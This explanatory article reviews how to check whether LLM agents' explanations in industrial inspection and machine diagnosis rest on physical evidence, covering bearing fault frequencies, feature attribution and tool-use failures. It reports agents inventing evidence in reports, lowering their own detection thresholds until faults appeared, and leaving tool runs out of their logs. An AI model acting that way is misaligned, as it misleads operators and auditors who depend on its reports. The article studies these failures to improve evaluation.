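# Evaluating whether LLM agents' explanations in industrial inspection rest on physical evidence

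## What an inspection agent does and what grounding means

Industrial inspection means examining a part, tool or machine to decide whether it is fit for use. Inspectors do this by eye, with gauges, and with X-rays or ultrasound when the flaw is inside the material. In many plants, trained classifiers now help them by labeling images or vibration signals. An inspection agent adds a large language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants, to this equipment. The model can call programs, known as tools, to do things like calculate a spectrum or detect defects. It then returns a verdict on the item, with reasons in ordinary language.

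A language model can write fluent reasons whether or not physical evidence supports them, so its reasons need to be tested separately from its verdict. Many of the measured results on such systems come from machine diagnosis and process monitoring. Fewer come from inspecting finished parts, so applying the results there requires some caution.

### What an inspection decides

*Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), treats inspection as using a measurement to decide whether an item meets a stated requirement. The requirement is usually one or two limits on a property, such as the length of a gauge block. The item conforms if the true value of that property lies within the limits.

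On a production line the decision often has more than two outcomes. In *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026), a system for classifying surface defects, fixed rules send each item to acceptance, rework, rejection or human review. An item goes to human review when the classifier's confidence is below 0.90 or its two most likely classes are less than 0.10 apart. Otherwise the outcome depends on the severity of the predicted defect: low means accept, medium means rework and high means reject. An accepted item may therefore still have a defect that the factory has decided to tolerate. In *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture for Traceable, Risk-Aware Human-AI Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026), the person who takes over a case receives the proposed answer, the checks it failed and a request for the minimum further information the system needs.

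Inspection gives a measurement of an item, not its true value, so two errors remain possible even when the reasoning is good: a missed defect, where a bad item passes, and a false reject, where a good item fails. Metrologists call the risks of these errors consumer's risk and producer's risk, after the party that bears the loss. For a given measurement, a stricter acceptance limit lets fewer bad items through but scraps more good ones. The consequences of the two errors can differ greatly. A false reject wastes a part or some machine time, whereas an internal flaw in a casting or weld can lead to catastrophic failure, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out for X-ray inspection in *INSIGHTX AGENT*.

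### One case from sensor to verdict

*LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that judges how worn a milling cutter is, and describes one case in enough detail to follow from start to finish. The system inspects the cutter rather than the workpiece, but inspecting a workpiece would involve much the same steps.

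Three accelerometers record the machine's vibration along three axes, 50,000 times a second. The software takes one second of signal from the steady part of each cutting pass. A signal-processing program then reduces that second to 84 features, 28 for each axis. Some describe the size of the vibration, such as its average and spread, and others describe how its energy is distributed over frequencies.

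The specialist model comes next. It is a trained model, separate from the language model, that returns a class label. Here it is a small neural network for sequences that takes ten of the 84 features over seven consecutive passes and labels the wear as incipient, normal or severe. After the 18th pass of one cutter, it returned "incipient" with a confidence of only 0.55. A second classifier, which uses all 84 features of the current pass, also returned "incipient", with a confidence of 0.88.

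The software also computes how much each of the ten features mattered by replacing them one at a time with their training-data averages and measuring the change in the network's score for "incipient". Average vibration on the z axis counted most strongly against the label (−3.71), and average vibration on the x axis counted most strongly for it (+3.52). Three of the five most influential features counted against the label.

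The software then follows a fixed rule to decide whether a person should check the case, and raises a review flag if the network's confidence is below 0.85 or the two classifiers disagree. The flag sets the recommended action to "review now". Without the flag, the action is "replace" for severe wear and "continue" for anything less. The software saves all these values in an evidence record, the structured set of numbers and labels for the case.

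A language model comes in only at this stage. It reads the record and writes a report for the operator. The report for the 18th pass listed which of the five features supported the label and which counted against it. It also included the reversal of the trends, a warning that the label was a model's output and not a measurement of wear, and the instruction to review. The wear measured 0.0629 mm under the microscope, so the label was correct, since the incipient band ends at 0.08 mm.

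The language model in this system reads a finished record and calls no tools. In a full inspection agent, the model is the orchestrator, which chooses the tools, reads their outputs, may run more tools, and writes the answer. *DUCTILE* (2026), a paper on engineering analysis, defines an LLM agent as something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The text and tool calls from this loop form the agent's reasoning trace.

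### Why a language model sits on top

When a specialist model already gives a label, the usual reason for adding a language model is that it can use mixed evidence. Kim (2026) points out in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* that a single prompt can combine alarms, summarised sensor data, tool results, extracts from manuals, maintenance history and technicians' notes. No vibration classifier accepts all of these inputs. Remanufacturing clearly needs this ability, because worn products come back in unpredictable condition and, according to *Transforming Remanufacturing Automation with Large Language Models* (2026), a reliable assessment has to combine records, perception and test results.

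Another attraction of a language model is that operators can ask it questions. A defect detector outputs a box on an image and a confidence score, and Liu and colleagues complain that an operator cannot ask it why it marked that region or what the flaw might lead to. A language model can also write reports, but most of the benefit there seems to come from organising the facts well, which a template can do. Chen and colleagues had three experienced machining engineers rate reports without knowing their origin. The engineers preferred the language model's reports to those from a plain template that listed the same facts, but a better template, which grouped the features and summarised the trends by rule, recovered 59 to 77% of the improvement.

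These gains come with new ways to fail. The language model can invent evidence. When Chen and colleagues supplied only the label and its confidence, 228 of 349 readable reports contained claims about features or trends that had no basis in the input. A model that does have evidence may overstate weak or conflicting results. *Agentic4PDM* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) gives this risk as a reason for putting fixed controls around its agent. Adding a language model can also lower diagnostic accuracy. In Kim's main test, on faults in a simulated chemical plant, the specialist model alone was right in 83.33% of cases, while language models that saw its label alongside the process data were right in 77.43%.

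### From feature scores to agents

Engineers in this field used automated explanations of diagnoses before language models existed. They widely adopted feature-attribution methods such as SHAP and LIME for fault diagnosis. These methods score each input by how much it moved a particular prediction. The scores are useful to people who build classifiers but less useful to machine operators, who can't readily work out from a chart of scores whether to change the cutter. Several of the methods also rely on random sampling, so two runs on the same case can give slightly different scores.

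Language models were first used to explain the output of diagnostic programs in plain language. Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024), in *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, connected GPT-4 to a diagnostic program at a liquid-sodium test facility. The program contains equations for heat and flow in a fault-free plant. When sensor readings stop satisfying an equation, the program treats the sensors and components in that equation as possible causes. Operators added a false 10 °C to one thermocouple's reading, and about a minute later five equations failed, a pattern that only a fault in that thermocouple would produce. GPT-4 explained the pattern correctly.

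GPT-4 correctly concluded that a second thermocouple was working properly, but its explanation hardly supported that conclusion. It cited a steadily rising average and a growing scatter, and described the scatter as readings becoming less consistent. Those observations would fit a failing sensor at least as well.

In 2025, *Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis*, by Lee, Vidyaratne and colleagues, removed the diagnostic program and had language models find faults in simulated air-conditioning data and explain each answer. The models did best on summary statistics and worse on raw readings, which is a good argument for leaving the arithmetic to tools. Liu and colleagues' X-ray system, from the same year, leaves detection to a tool. Its orchestrator calls a defect detector, treats the detected regions as hypotheses, and then runs a review step meant to remove false alarms. The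 system reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) of 96.54% on a public set of X-ray images, but this score does not measure the quality of its reasons.

By 2026 agents were choosing their own measurements. In the system of Nguyen and colleagues, a language model identifies which signal properties are still unclear in a case and selects from 25 registered analysis tools to measure them. In its standard mode it also receives the labels assigned by two trained classifiers. Such an agent can base its verdict on several kinds of evidence, and its explanation may mention only some of them.

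### Three questions about an explanation

An evaluator can check an explanation against the inspected item, the evidence record, or the process that produced the decision. Papers often merge these checks, although an explanation can pass any two and fail the third.

An explanation is physically grounded when the condition it names in the inspected item produced the evidence it cites. For example, damage in a bearing causes impacts at a rate determined by the bearing's geometry and the shaft speed. *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) uses this relationship by putting a predicted fault frequency into the evidence record, where anyone can compare it with the theoretical value.

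The leading evidence in the milling case has no such physical basis. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the average of an accelerometer signal mainly reflects sensor offset and slow drift, and they assign it no physical meaning. Because drift and wear both increase with cutting time, a classifier can use the average to predict wear even though the wear did not cause it. The averages of the three axes nevertheless ranked highest among the ten selected features, and two of them dominated the verdict on the 18th pass. The classifier's F1 score, averaged over the three wear classes, was 98.38% on unseen passes of familiar cutters but 55.91% on cutters absent from the training data. Chen and colleagues think the averages may account for part of the gap.

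Report fidelity is whether every number and statement in the explanation matches the values that the tools returned. A script can check much of this, but a report can score perfectly even when the verdict is wrong. In another case from the same study, on a different milling dataset, the classifier labelled a normally worn tool as severely worn, and all the leading features supported the wrong label. The language model accurately reported the label, its evidence and the review flag. Without the flag, an operator would have received an accurate report of a false reject.

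An explanation is faithful when it states what actually drove the verdict. In the 18th-pass case, the instruction to review came from a single comparison, 0.55 against a threshold of 0.85. The conflict among the features and the reversed trends played no part in that rule, but an operator could easily mistake them for the reason, because the report explains at some length how they relate and all of them are in the record.

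This invented example shows how the three properties differ. A rig taps a cast bracket and a microphone records the ring. Intact brackets ring at about 5,000 Hz, and a crack lowers the pitch by making the casting less stiff. For one bracket, a spectrum tool returns 4,810 Hz with the note "low, indicates crack", and a camera-based classifier returns the label "cracked". The agent rejects the bracket and gives the low pitch as its reason. The bracket does have a crack, so the verdict is correct in every row of the table.

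| Invented version | What happened | Physical grounding | Report fidelity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose clamp | The crack was too small to affect the ring; a loose clamp lowered the pitch. The agent quoted 4,810 Hz and decided on it. | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Swapped digits | The crack lowered the pitch and the agent decided on it, but its text gives 4,180 Hz. | Holds | Fails | Holds |
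| Borrowed label | The crack lowered the pitch and the text gives 4,810 Hz, but the agent followed the camera's label and would have rejected the bracket at any pitch. | Holds | Holds | Fails |

All three versions score full marks for accuracy, but problems begin with the next bracket. With the loose clamp, the agent will reject sound castings until someone tightens the clamp, and after that it will pass castings with small cracks. With the swapped digits, anyone who repeats the test will look for a frequency the bracket never had. With the borrowed label, an engineer who adjusts the frequency limit to reduce false rejects will see no change.

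Papers use the word "faithful" in different senses. Chen and colleagues count a report as "fully faithful" when it is complete, matches the evidence record and reproduces the prescribed action, so their measure combines report fidelity with completeness. Of 552 reports, 550 met that standard. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) uses the word in the causal sense, warning that an agent's stated rationale may have had no influence on the outcome and may only justify it afterwards. Separately, the same discussion faults existing methods for not checking whether the available evidence supports each reasoning step. *TRACER* (2026) reports gains in "provenance faithfulness" for a system that links claims in an answer to the tool calls behind them. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of evidence tracing, lists support for individual claims and the tracking of influence as separate capabilities,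 and finds little integration of them in existing systems. A published faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the researchers compared the text with a record or changed the evidence and checked whether the verdict changed.

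## From sensor signal to physical evidence

A computed feature counts as evidence of a physical condition when that condition would produce the value through a known mechanism and the item's other likely states would not. Many features meet only the first requirement. Kim gave language models two summaries of the same bearing recording. The generic one included an impulse factor (the highest peak divided by the average size of the signal) of 8.66, more than double the normal value. Damage raises the impulse factor because a ball makes a sharp knock when it rolls over a pit. But a pit in either ring or a chipped ball can raise it, so a high value suggests damage but doesn't show which part is damaged.

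The other summary reported a peak at 108.4 Hz alongside a theoretical value of 107.3 Hz for an outer-ring defect. It was far more specific, and it made most of the models less likely to abandon a correct answer after wrong advice. Anyone who knows the bearing's dimensions and speed can recompute the theoretical value without a trained model.

### Checking an outer-race diagnosis

A ball bearing has an inner ring that turns with the shaft, an outer ring that stays still, and balls that roll between them in grooves called races. A cage keeps the balls evenly spaced. When one race has a pit, every ball that passes over the pit causes a small impact, and the rate of these impacts depends on which race is pitted.

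If the balls roll without slipping, the cage turns at (f / 2) × (1 − (d / D) × cos α) revolutions per second. Here f is the shaft speed in revolutions per second, d is the diameter of a ball, and D is the diameter of the circle through the ball centres. The contact angle α describes how far the line of load through each ball tilts away from the radial direction. A pit in the outer race stays in one place, so each of the n balls passes it once per turn of the cage. This gives the ball-pass frequency of the outer race (BPFO):

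BPFO = (n / 2) × f × (1 − (d / D) × cos α)

A pit in the inner race moves with the shaft, so the difference between shaft speed and cage speed sets the rate at which it meets the balls. The ball-pass frequency of the inner race (BPFI) is therefore:

BPFI = (n / 2) × f × (1 + (d / D) × cos α)

The shaft in Kim's recording turned at 1,796 revolutions per minute, or 29.93 per second. With 9 balls, a diameter ratio d / D of about 0.203 and a contact angle of zero, the formulas give 107.3 Hz for the outer race and 162.1 Hz for the inner race, the same values as in Kim's evidence.

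An agent usually receives such theoretical values ready-made, so the geometry behind them is worth checking. The two formulas add up to n × f, so dividing the sum of the two frequencies, 269.4 Hz, by f, 29.93 Hz, gives 9.0, the number of balls. Dividing their difference, 54.8 Hz, by their sum gives the diameter ratio, 0.203. The same geometry also reproduces the other two frequencies in Kim's evidence, 11.9 Hz for cage rotation and 70.5 Hz for ball spin.

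This arithmetic shows that the four frequencies are consistent with each other, but they would also be consistent if someone had entered the dimensions of the wrong bearing. *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* identifies the drive-end bearing in this public Case Western Reserve University dataset as an SKF 6205-2RS. An inspector would still need to compare the ball count and diameters with the maker's dimensions for that type. This check matters most after a repair. If a workshop fitted a bearing with eight balls and the same proportions, its outer-race frequency would be 95.4 Hz, and an agent using the old value would look for damage at the wrong frequency.

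The impact rate is hard to see in an ordinary spectrum because each impact makes the metal ring briefly at its own, much higher frequencies. A bell likewise rings at the same pitch however often someone strikes it. The information about the pit is in the timing of these bursts of ringing. In Kim's recording, 73.9% of the signal's energy lay between 3,000 and 6,000 Hz and only 0.2% lay below 500 Hz.

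An envelope spectrum recovers that timing. The software usually starts by filtering the signal to keep the band in which the metal rings. It then traces the outline, or envelope, of the bursts, often with the Hilbert transform, which produces a copy of the signal with every frequency component shifted by a quarter of a cycle. The envelope's height at any moment is the square root of the sum of the squares of the signal and its shifted copy. A Fourier transform of the envelope then shows how often the bursts recur. A pit in the outer race should produce peaks at BPFO and its multiples. A pit in the inner race should produce them at BPFI, but its impacts grow and fade with each turn of the shaft, which makes them harder to detect in short recordings.

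The claim to check is "peak at 108.4 Hz, so outer-race defect". Kim's window contains 4,096 samples taken at 12,000 per second, or about a third of a second of signal. A Fourier transform of that window returns values only at multiples of 12,000 / 4,096 = 2.93 Hz, known as bins. The theoretical outer-race defect frequency, 107.3 Hz, falls between the 36th multiple (105.5 Hz) and the 37th (108.4 Hz). It is closer to the 37th, so a defect at exactly the theoretical frequency would normally show its peak at 108.4 Hz.

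The reported error of 1.1 Hz is therefore the distance from the theoretical value to the nearest bin. A steady tone anywhere between about 106.9 and 109.9 Hz would peak in the same bin. This peak would not support an agent's explanation that the 1.1 Hz arose because the shaft was running slightly fast. Bins of 0.5 Hz would require a two-second recording.

The diagnosis doesn't need such fine resolution. The inner-race frequency is 18 bins from the peak, and the nearest multiple of the shaft speed, 119.7 Hz, is almost four bins away. The peak stood 23.5 times above the local background, and a second peak at twice the outer-race frequency stood 19.3 times above it, as expected from regular impacts. An agent could fairly report that impacts recur at the outer-race rate to within about 3 Hz, and that this strongly supports an outer-race defect. It could not infer the pit's size or the bearing's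 remaining life from these values.

### A correct value with a weak physical link

By contrast, the most influential features in Chen and colleagues' milling-cutter system are hard to connect to wear, although they are easy to calculate correctly. Some of the system's ten features do have a physical explanation. For example, the root mean square (RMS) of the vibration measures its overall energy, which should increase as the worn area on the cutting edge grows and the cutting forces rise.

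The average of the accelerometer signal has no comparable explanation. A vibrating machine moves back and forth around the same position, so its acceleration should average out to almost zero over one second whether the cutter is sharp or blunt. The remaining average comes from the sensor's offset and drift, which may give the classifier a rough measure of how long the cutter has been in use.

That would be enough to do well in the main test. Chen and colleagues split the data by cutting pass, so passes from the same cutter appeared in both the training and test sets. Each test window shared most of its seven passes with training windows, and neighbouring passes had almost identical wear. The F1 score of 98.38% therefore measures how well the classifier recognises a stage in the life of a cutter it was trained on. The 55.91% on cutters not used in training is the mean of three tests, each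 using two cutters for training and the third for testing. The individual scores ranged from 47.42% to 64.74%.

Elapsed time is a poor substitute for wear because cutters wear at different rates. The three cutters reached the 0.08 mm limit for incipient wear at passes 16, 69 and 18. A classifier that had learned a time limit from the first and third would label the second as normally worn about fifty passes too early.

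The other results don't support attributing the whole drop in accuracy to drift. One of the cutters vibrated much more strongly late in its life than the others, with an average x-axis RMS of 0.222 against 0.132 and 0.133. RMS has a plausible physical link to wear, but it still transferred badly between cutters. Chen and colleagues also replaced the wear labels with labels based only on the pass number. If the accelerometer averages indicated the pass number on every cutter, vibration data should have predicted these labels well, but the score on unseen cutters was only 50.37%. Adding force and acoustic-emission sensors to the input raised it to 92.00%.

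The averages may still track elapsed time within the life of a single cutter, which is all that Chen and colleagues suggest. They leave removing these features to future work. Until someone retrains the classifier without them, nobody can say how much of the 98.38% depends on drift.

### What a feature attribution describes

Feature attribution can help to uncover this kind of problem. The attributions in the milling case come from single-feature ablation, which sets one feature at a time to its training average in all seven passes. For feature j, the calculation is:

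Δj = score(x) − score(x with feature j at its average)

The score is the network's raw output for the class it predicted, before conversion to a probability. A positive difference means the feature's actual value raised the score for that class. Ten features require only ten extra runs, and the same input always gives the same attributions. Chen and colleagues chose the method because it is simple and repeatable.

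When features are correlated, opposite signs need not reflect opposite physical effects. An operator who saw −3.71 for the z-axis average and +3.52 for the x-axis average on the 18th pass could easily conclude that one sensor's data indicated wear and the other's a fresh edge.

A small invented example shows why. Suppose features a and b both rise with wear and always have the same value. One classifier calculates its score as 3a − 2b, and another uses 0.5a + 0.5b. When both features equal 1, both classifiers return a score of 1, and they will agree on every other part as long as a and b remain equal. Ablation, with zero as the average, gives different explanations:

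| Invented classifier | Score at a = b = 1 | Attribution of a | Attribution of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3a − 2b | 1 | +3 | −2 |
| 0.5a + 0.5b | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The part is the same in both rows, so the negative value for b comes entirely from the weights the first classifier happened to learn.

Ablation can also create inputs that no machine could produce. For any vibration signal, the square of the RMS equals the square of the average plus the square of the standard deviation. Chen and colleagues' ten features include all three quantities for the x and y axes. Changing only one of the three breaks this relationship, so the attribution partly depends on how the classifier responds to an impossible signal.

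For these reasons, an attribution describes the classifier, not the part. Chen and colleagues make the same distinction and instruct the language model in its prompt not to add physical causes to its report. This is a sensible precaution, but an operator may still assume a physical link when a report accurately lists "supporting" features. The attributions are more useful to an engineer auditing the classifier. For example, a large attribution for a feature that mostly measures sensor drift is a good reason to investigate the training data.

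### Heat maps and machine sounds

Similar methods exist for images and sound. Ahangar, Farhat and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI-Driven Quality and Condition Monitoring in Smart Manufacturing*, applied several of them to photographs of castings and metal surfaces and to recordings of machines. In the casting task, an example of finished-part inspection, a classifier separated defect-free parts from those with defects such as blowholes or cracks. The researchers then produced heat maps of the image regions that influenced its answer.

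Saliency, occlusion and Grad-CAM maps are calculated differently. A saliency map shows how much a tiny change to each pixel would change the class score. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the score falls. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps from a late layer of the network, weights each by its influence on the score and adds them together. It then discards negative values, so it shows the regions that supported a class but not those that counted against it. Its maps are also coarse, which is a problem when the flaw is a thin crack.

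Heat maps can reveal some errors. If the bright area covers the background or a stamped part number, the classifier is probably using something other than the flaw. When the bright area covers a dark spot on the casting, the score depends on the pixels there, but the map doesn't show whether the spot is a blowhole, a grease mark or a shadow, and it gives no information about depth. Occlusion also has a problem similar to the one with ablation, because covering a patch creates an image unlike the castings in the training data.

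The bearing calculation had a theoretical frequency to compare with the measured peak. The *Multi-level Information Integration Framework* paper points out that an attribution map provides no such reference value, so someone usually has to judge by eye whether it makes physical sense. The metal-surface images came with boxes marking the known defects, which offered a partial substitute. Ahangar and colleagues checked whether the bright regions coincided with these boxes. This is a useful test of location, but it can't show which property of the marked area the detector responded to.

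The detector's accuracy also limits what its heat maps can show. At best, its predicted boxes had a mean overlap of about 0.44 with the marked ones, measured as the shared area divided by the total area covered by both. Ahangar and colleagues interpreted the heat maps by eye and did not develop a numerical score for the explanations. The comparison with boxes supports the claim that a detector can respond to the right part of an image, which is narrower than their conclusion that the methods link model behaviour to physical defect and fault mechanisms.

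Ahangar and colleagues trained a program on recordings of machines operating normally and had it score how unusual each later fragment of sound was. The program received seven features for each 64-millisecond fragment, including loudness and spectral centroid, a measure of how bright the sound is. SHAP then split each score into a fixed baseline plus a contribution from each feature. They chose features that correspond to things an operator can hear, so an explanation such as "louder and brighter than normal" is easy to check by listening.

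SHAP is much less useful for finding the cause. A worn bearing could make a machine sound louder and brighter, but so could a loose cover or another machine nearby. None of the seven features measures how often an impact repeats, so they can't be compared with a ball-pass frequency. SHAP also explains the score but does not justify the alarm threshold. This system flagged fragments that scored above the 90th percentile, and about a tenth of the fragments used to set such a threshold will exceed it even if every machine is healthy.

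### Predicting a frequency next to each diagnosis

The *Multi-level Information Integration Framework* paper tries to give each diagnosis its own reference value. Its Diagnostic Evidence Network (DENet) takes a short segment of vibration signal and predicts a fault class and a characteristic frequency to compare with the theoretical one.

During training, the target frequency for a damaged bearing is the theoretical frequency of its fault, and for a healthy bearing it is the shaft frequency. A network could succeed by memorising one frequency for each class. To discourage that, the training software stretches or compresses about half the signals in time, by a factor between 0.8 and 1.25, and adjusts the target frequency to match.

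The researchers measured the errors on bearings with artificial damage from two public collections. The Paderborn data covered one shaft speed, and the Jiangnan University data covered three.

| Data | Fault | Mean error (Hz) | Median error (Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paderborn | Outer race | 1.26 | 0.78 |
| Paderborn | Inner race | 12.35 | 4.21 |
| Paderborn | Both faults | 6.17 | 1.37 |
| Jiangnan | Outer race | 4.62 | 3.88 |
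| Jiangnan | Inner race | 10.21 | 8.63 |
| Jiangnan | Ball | 3.49 | 2.73 |
| Jiangnan | All three faults | 6.10 | 4.33 |

The Jiangnan result is more informative than the Paderborn one because Paderborn has only one speed. Each fault there has a single correct frequency, so a network that recognised the fault could return a memorised value. The researchers excluded the Case Western data from this evaluation for much the same reason. With Jiangnan's three speeds, predicting the best possible constant for each fault would give a mean error of 9.37 Hz. DENet's mean error of 6.10 Hz is clearly lower, so it must be using some information about speed from the signal.

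Even so, DENet doesn't measure the frequency the way an envelope spectrum does. Each Paderborn segment lasts 16 milliseconds, long enough for about 1.2 outer-race impacts, and a Fourier transform of it would have bins 62.5 Hz wide. The researchers suggest that the network relies on other signal features related to fault and speed, such as how quickly the ringing dies away. In one case, DENet predicted 74.63 Hz against a theoretical 76.32 Hz. A report can correctly state that the prediction is within 1.69 Hz of theory, but not that anyone measured impacts at 74.63 Hz.

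The comparison can still help identify mistakes. Among the Paderborn segments that DENet diagnosed as faulty, 5 of the 14,315 diagnoses with a deviation below 5 Hz were wrong (0.03%), compared with 205 of the 1,339 with a deviation above 20 Hz (15.31%). Large deviations also flagged a few errors that the classifier made with high confidence. Among diagnoses with confidence above 0.99, 7 of 905 were wrong when the deviation exceeded 10 Hz, compared with 7 of 15,960 when it did not.

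Overall, though, the classifier's confidence separated right from wrong diagnoses better than frequency deviation did. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. On the Paderborn data it was 0.983 for confidence and 0.970 for frequency deviation, and on the Jiangnan data it was 0.969 and 0.871. Frequency deviation is therefore best treated as an additional check.

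The frequency check doesn't catch missed damage, the error that matters most in inspection. In one Paderborn test run, DENet labelled 182 damaged segments as normal, 178 of them from bearings with inner-race damage. The check skipped all of these because it applies only to fault diagnoses. Extending it to normal diagnoses probably wouldn't help, because DENet predicts the diagnosis and the frequency from the same internal representation of the signal. When it mistakes a damaged bearing for a healthy one, its predicted frequency also tends to move towards the shaft frequency, the value expected for a healthy bearing.

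Catching these cases requires evidence from outside the network. The Paderborn recordings last four seconds, so an envelope spectrum of a full recording would have bins only 0.25 Hz wide. An inspection agent with access to the original signal could calculate that spectrum and look for a peak at 123.68 Hz, the inner-race frequency, before accepting the label "normal".

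## How agents choose tools and read their outputs

An inspection agent decides whether to calculate that envelope spectrum while working in a loop. At each step, the language model receives a context, which is all the input it has: the operator's question, the model's instructions, descriptions of the available tools and any results so far. It reasons in text, then either answers or requests a tool by giving the tool's name and arguments, the values to pass to it. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the model decides again. Researchers call this pattern ReAct, for reasoning and acting.

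Take a Paderborn bearing with inner-race damage that a classifier has labelled "normal". In a sound run, the model requests an envelope spectrum of the full four-second recording and passes the right shaft speed. It reads a peak at 123.7 Hz, compares it with the theoretical 123.68 Hz and reports inner-race damage. These invented variations show how the run could go wrong:

| Failure | What the agent does | What happens to the explanation |
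|---|---|---|
| No call | Accepts the label without calculating a spectrum | It claims "no sign of damage" with no measurement behind the claim |
| Wrong tool | Calculates an ordinary spectrum, which rarely shows the impact rate | It correctly reports no peak at 123.7 Hz, but the absence means little |
| Wrong argument | Passes a shaft speed that is 10% too low | It correctly reports no peak at 111.3 Hz, the wrong place to look |
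| Skipped step | Leaves out the filter that isolates the ringing | It reports a flat envelope spectrum because noise has hidden the peak |
| Misread result | Takes 123.7 Hz for the outer-race frequency | It quotes the right number and blames the wrong ring |
| Needless calls | On a healthy bearing, tries one filter after another until a peak appears | It cites the last result and omits the searches that found nothing |

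A script that compares the explanation with the evidence record should catch the first failure. It would miss the wrong tool, the wrong argument and the skipped step, because in those cases every quoted value did come from a tool. To find those errors, someone has to check the tool calls and their arguments against the procedure an expert would follow. Planning the whole procedure in advance doesn't remove the problem. Ke, Hu and colleagues (2025) warn that a model's first plan may put the steps in an illogical order, so *SignalLLM*, their general system for signal processing, adds a second planning stage to correct it.

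### Checking recordings for measurement faults

*Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics* (Hildenbrand, Diel et al., 2026) shows several of these failures in real runs. In its benchmark, agents looked for faults such as clipping, dropouts and slow drift in recordings of vehicle-interior noise. These faults come from the sensor or its handling, not from the vehicle, so the benchmark covers the data check that should come before an inspection.

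The test set has 50 synthetic ten-second recordings of an electric car's interior, 25 clean and 25 with faults of nine types. Software injected the faults, so the researchers know exactly what each fault is and when it starts and ends.

The agent has 13 tools. Four measure properties of a recording, such as its loudness over time or its changing spectrum. The other nine are detectors, one for each fault type, which compare a measurement with thresholds. The agent has to run the right measuring tool, pass its output to the right detector and supply the thresholds. A detector fails without thresholds, so an agent that has none must invent them.

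Hildenbrand and colleagues compared four configurations: no ready-made tools, tools without instructions, tools with instructions, and tools with instructions plus a file of suitable thresholds. They ran each configuration ten times on each of eight tasks. These are the average scores with the model GPT 5.6 terra:

| Task | Score | No tools | Tools only | With instructions | With thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
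| Is anything wrong? (one faulty recording) | Correct runs | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Is anything wrong? (one clean recording) | Correct runs | 2/10 | 5/10 | 2/10 | 10/10 |
| "A colleague is convinced" it is corrupted (one clean recording) | Correct runs | 1/10 | 9/10 | 3/10 | 10/10 |
| Which fault types? (one recording) | F1 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Which types, and when? (one recording) | F1 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
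| Which recordings are corrupted? (all 50) | Balanced accuracy | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Which fault types? (all 50) | F1 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Which types, and when? (all 50) | F1 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 1.00 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on faulty recordings and the accuracy on clean ones, so an agent that always gives the same answer scores 0.5. In the "when" tasks, a fault counts as found only if the agent names the right type and gives both the start and end times within a set tolerance. The tolerance is 0.10 to 0.25 seconds for most types and 0.60 seconds for slow trends.

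With instructions but no thresholds, the agent was right about the faulty recording in all ten runs, but this perfect score in the first row means little on its own because the agent also reported a fault in the clean recording in eight of ten runs. In the logs, the agent chose thresholds to suit the size of the measured values, and if a pass found no fault, it lowered them and tried again until faults appeared, which probably explains the false reports.

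In explaining such a run, the agent could truthfully state that the signal exceeded a threshold, but this would be poor evidence of a fault because the agent had picked the threshold to get that result. A script graded the runs by comparing the structured answers with the injected faults, and nobody graded the explanations. An agent that lowered its thresholds until it flagged a real fault therefore scored as well as one that used the right thresholds from the start.

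The threshold file removed nearly all the errors. Reading it was optional, but the agent read it in every run and passed the values on unchanged. The near-perfect scores show that this model can reliably carry out a prepared procedure, but not that it can work out how large a deviation has to be before it matters. A factory would have to establish that threshold for its own sensors and parts.

Instructions mainly changed which tools the agent called. Without them, it took measurements but called no detector in 29 of 80 runs, and it never ran all nine detectors in a single run, whereas with them it ran all nine in 71 of 80. Their effect on the answers was mixed. The score for naming the fault types in all 50 recordings rose from 0.61 to 0.82, but correct answers to the "colleague" question fell from nine to three. The fixed procedure still helps anyone auditing an explanation, because the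 record shows which detector made which decision.

Two runs went wrong even with the threshold file. In one, the agent lost its saved results and reported all 50 recordings as anomalous. In the other, it submitted leftover results from an abandoned attempt. Neither failure came from misusing a tool. The record of tool calls can also be wrong. In one run without ready-made tools, the agent found old tool files on the system and ran them, but its record listed no tool calls. An auditor who relied on that record would have concluded that the agent had invented its measurements.

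### Conflicting thresholds and a weaker model

In a second experiment, Hildenbrand and colleagues placed a corrupted threshold table in the agent's memory alongside the correct file. When the instructions mentioned both sources equally, the agent used only the correct table in 25 of 30 runs, only the corrupted one in 4, and both in 1. When the instructions recommended the correct file first, the agent used only that file in all 30 runs.

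Giving the model more time to reason was less effective. It consulted both tables in 11 of 30 runs, and its scores did not clearly improve. The four runs with the corrupted table are real cases of the wrong-argument failure. The detectors worked properly but made comparisons with the wrong limits, so a report that quoted their results would still have matched the evidence record.

The third experiment replaced the model with the weaker GPT 5.6 luna on three of the tasks:

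| Task, with GPT 5.6 luna | No tools | Tools only | With instructions | With thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which types, and when? (one recording) | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Which recordings are corrupted? (all 50) | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Which types, and when? (all 50) | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

The two models were indistinguishable at sorting corrupted recordings from clean ones. On the two harder tasks, luna reached only 0.80 with every aid, compared with 1.00 for terra, and its scores varied widely from run to run. Hildenbrand and colleagues conclude that no design of the surrounding software can overcome the limit set by a weak model.

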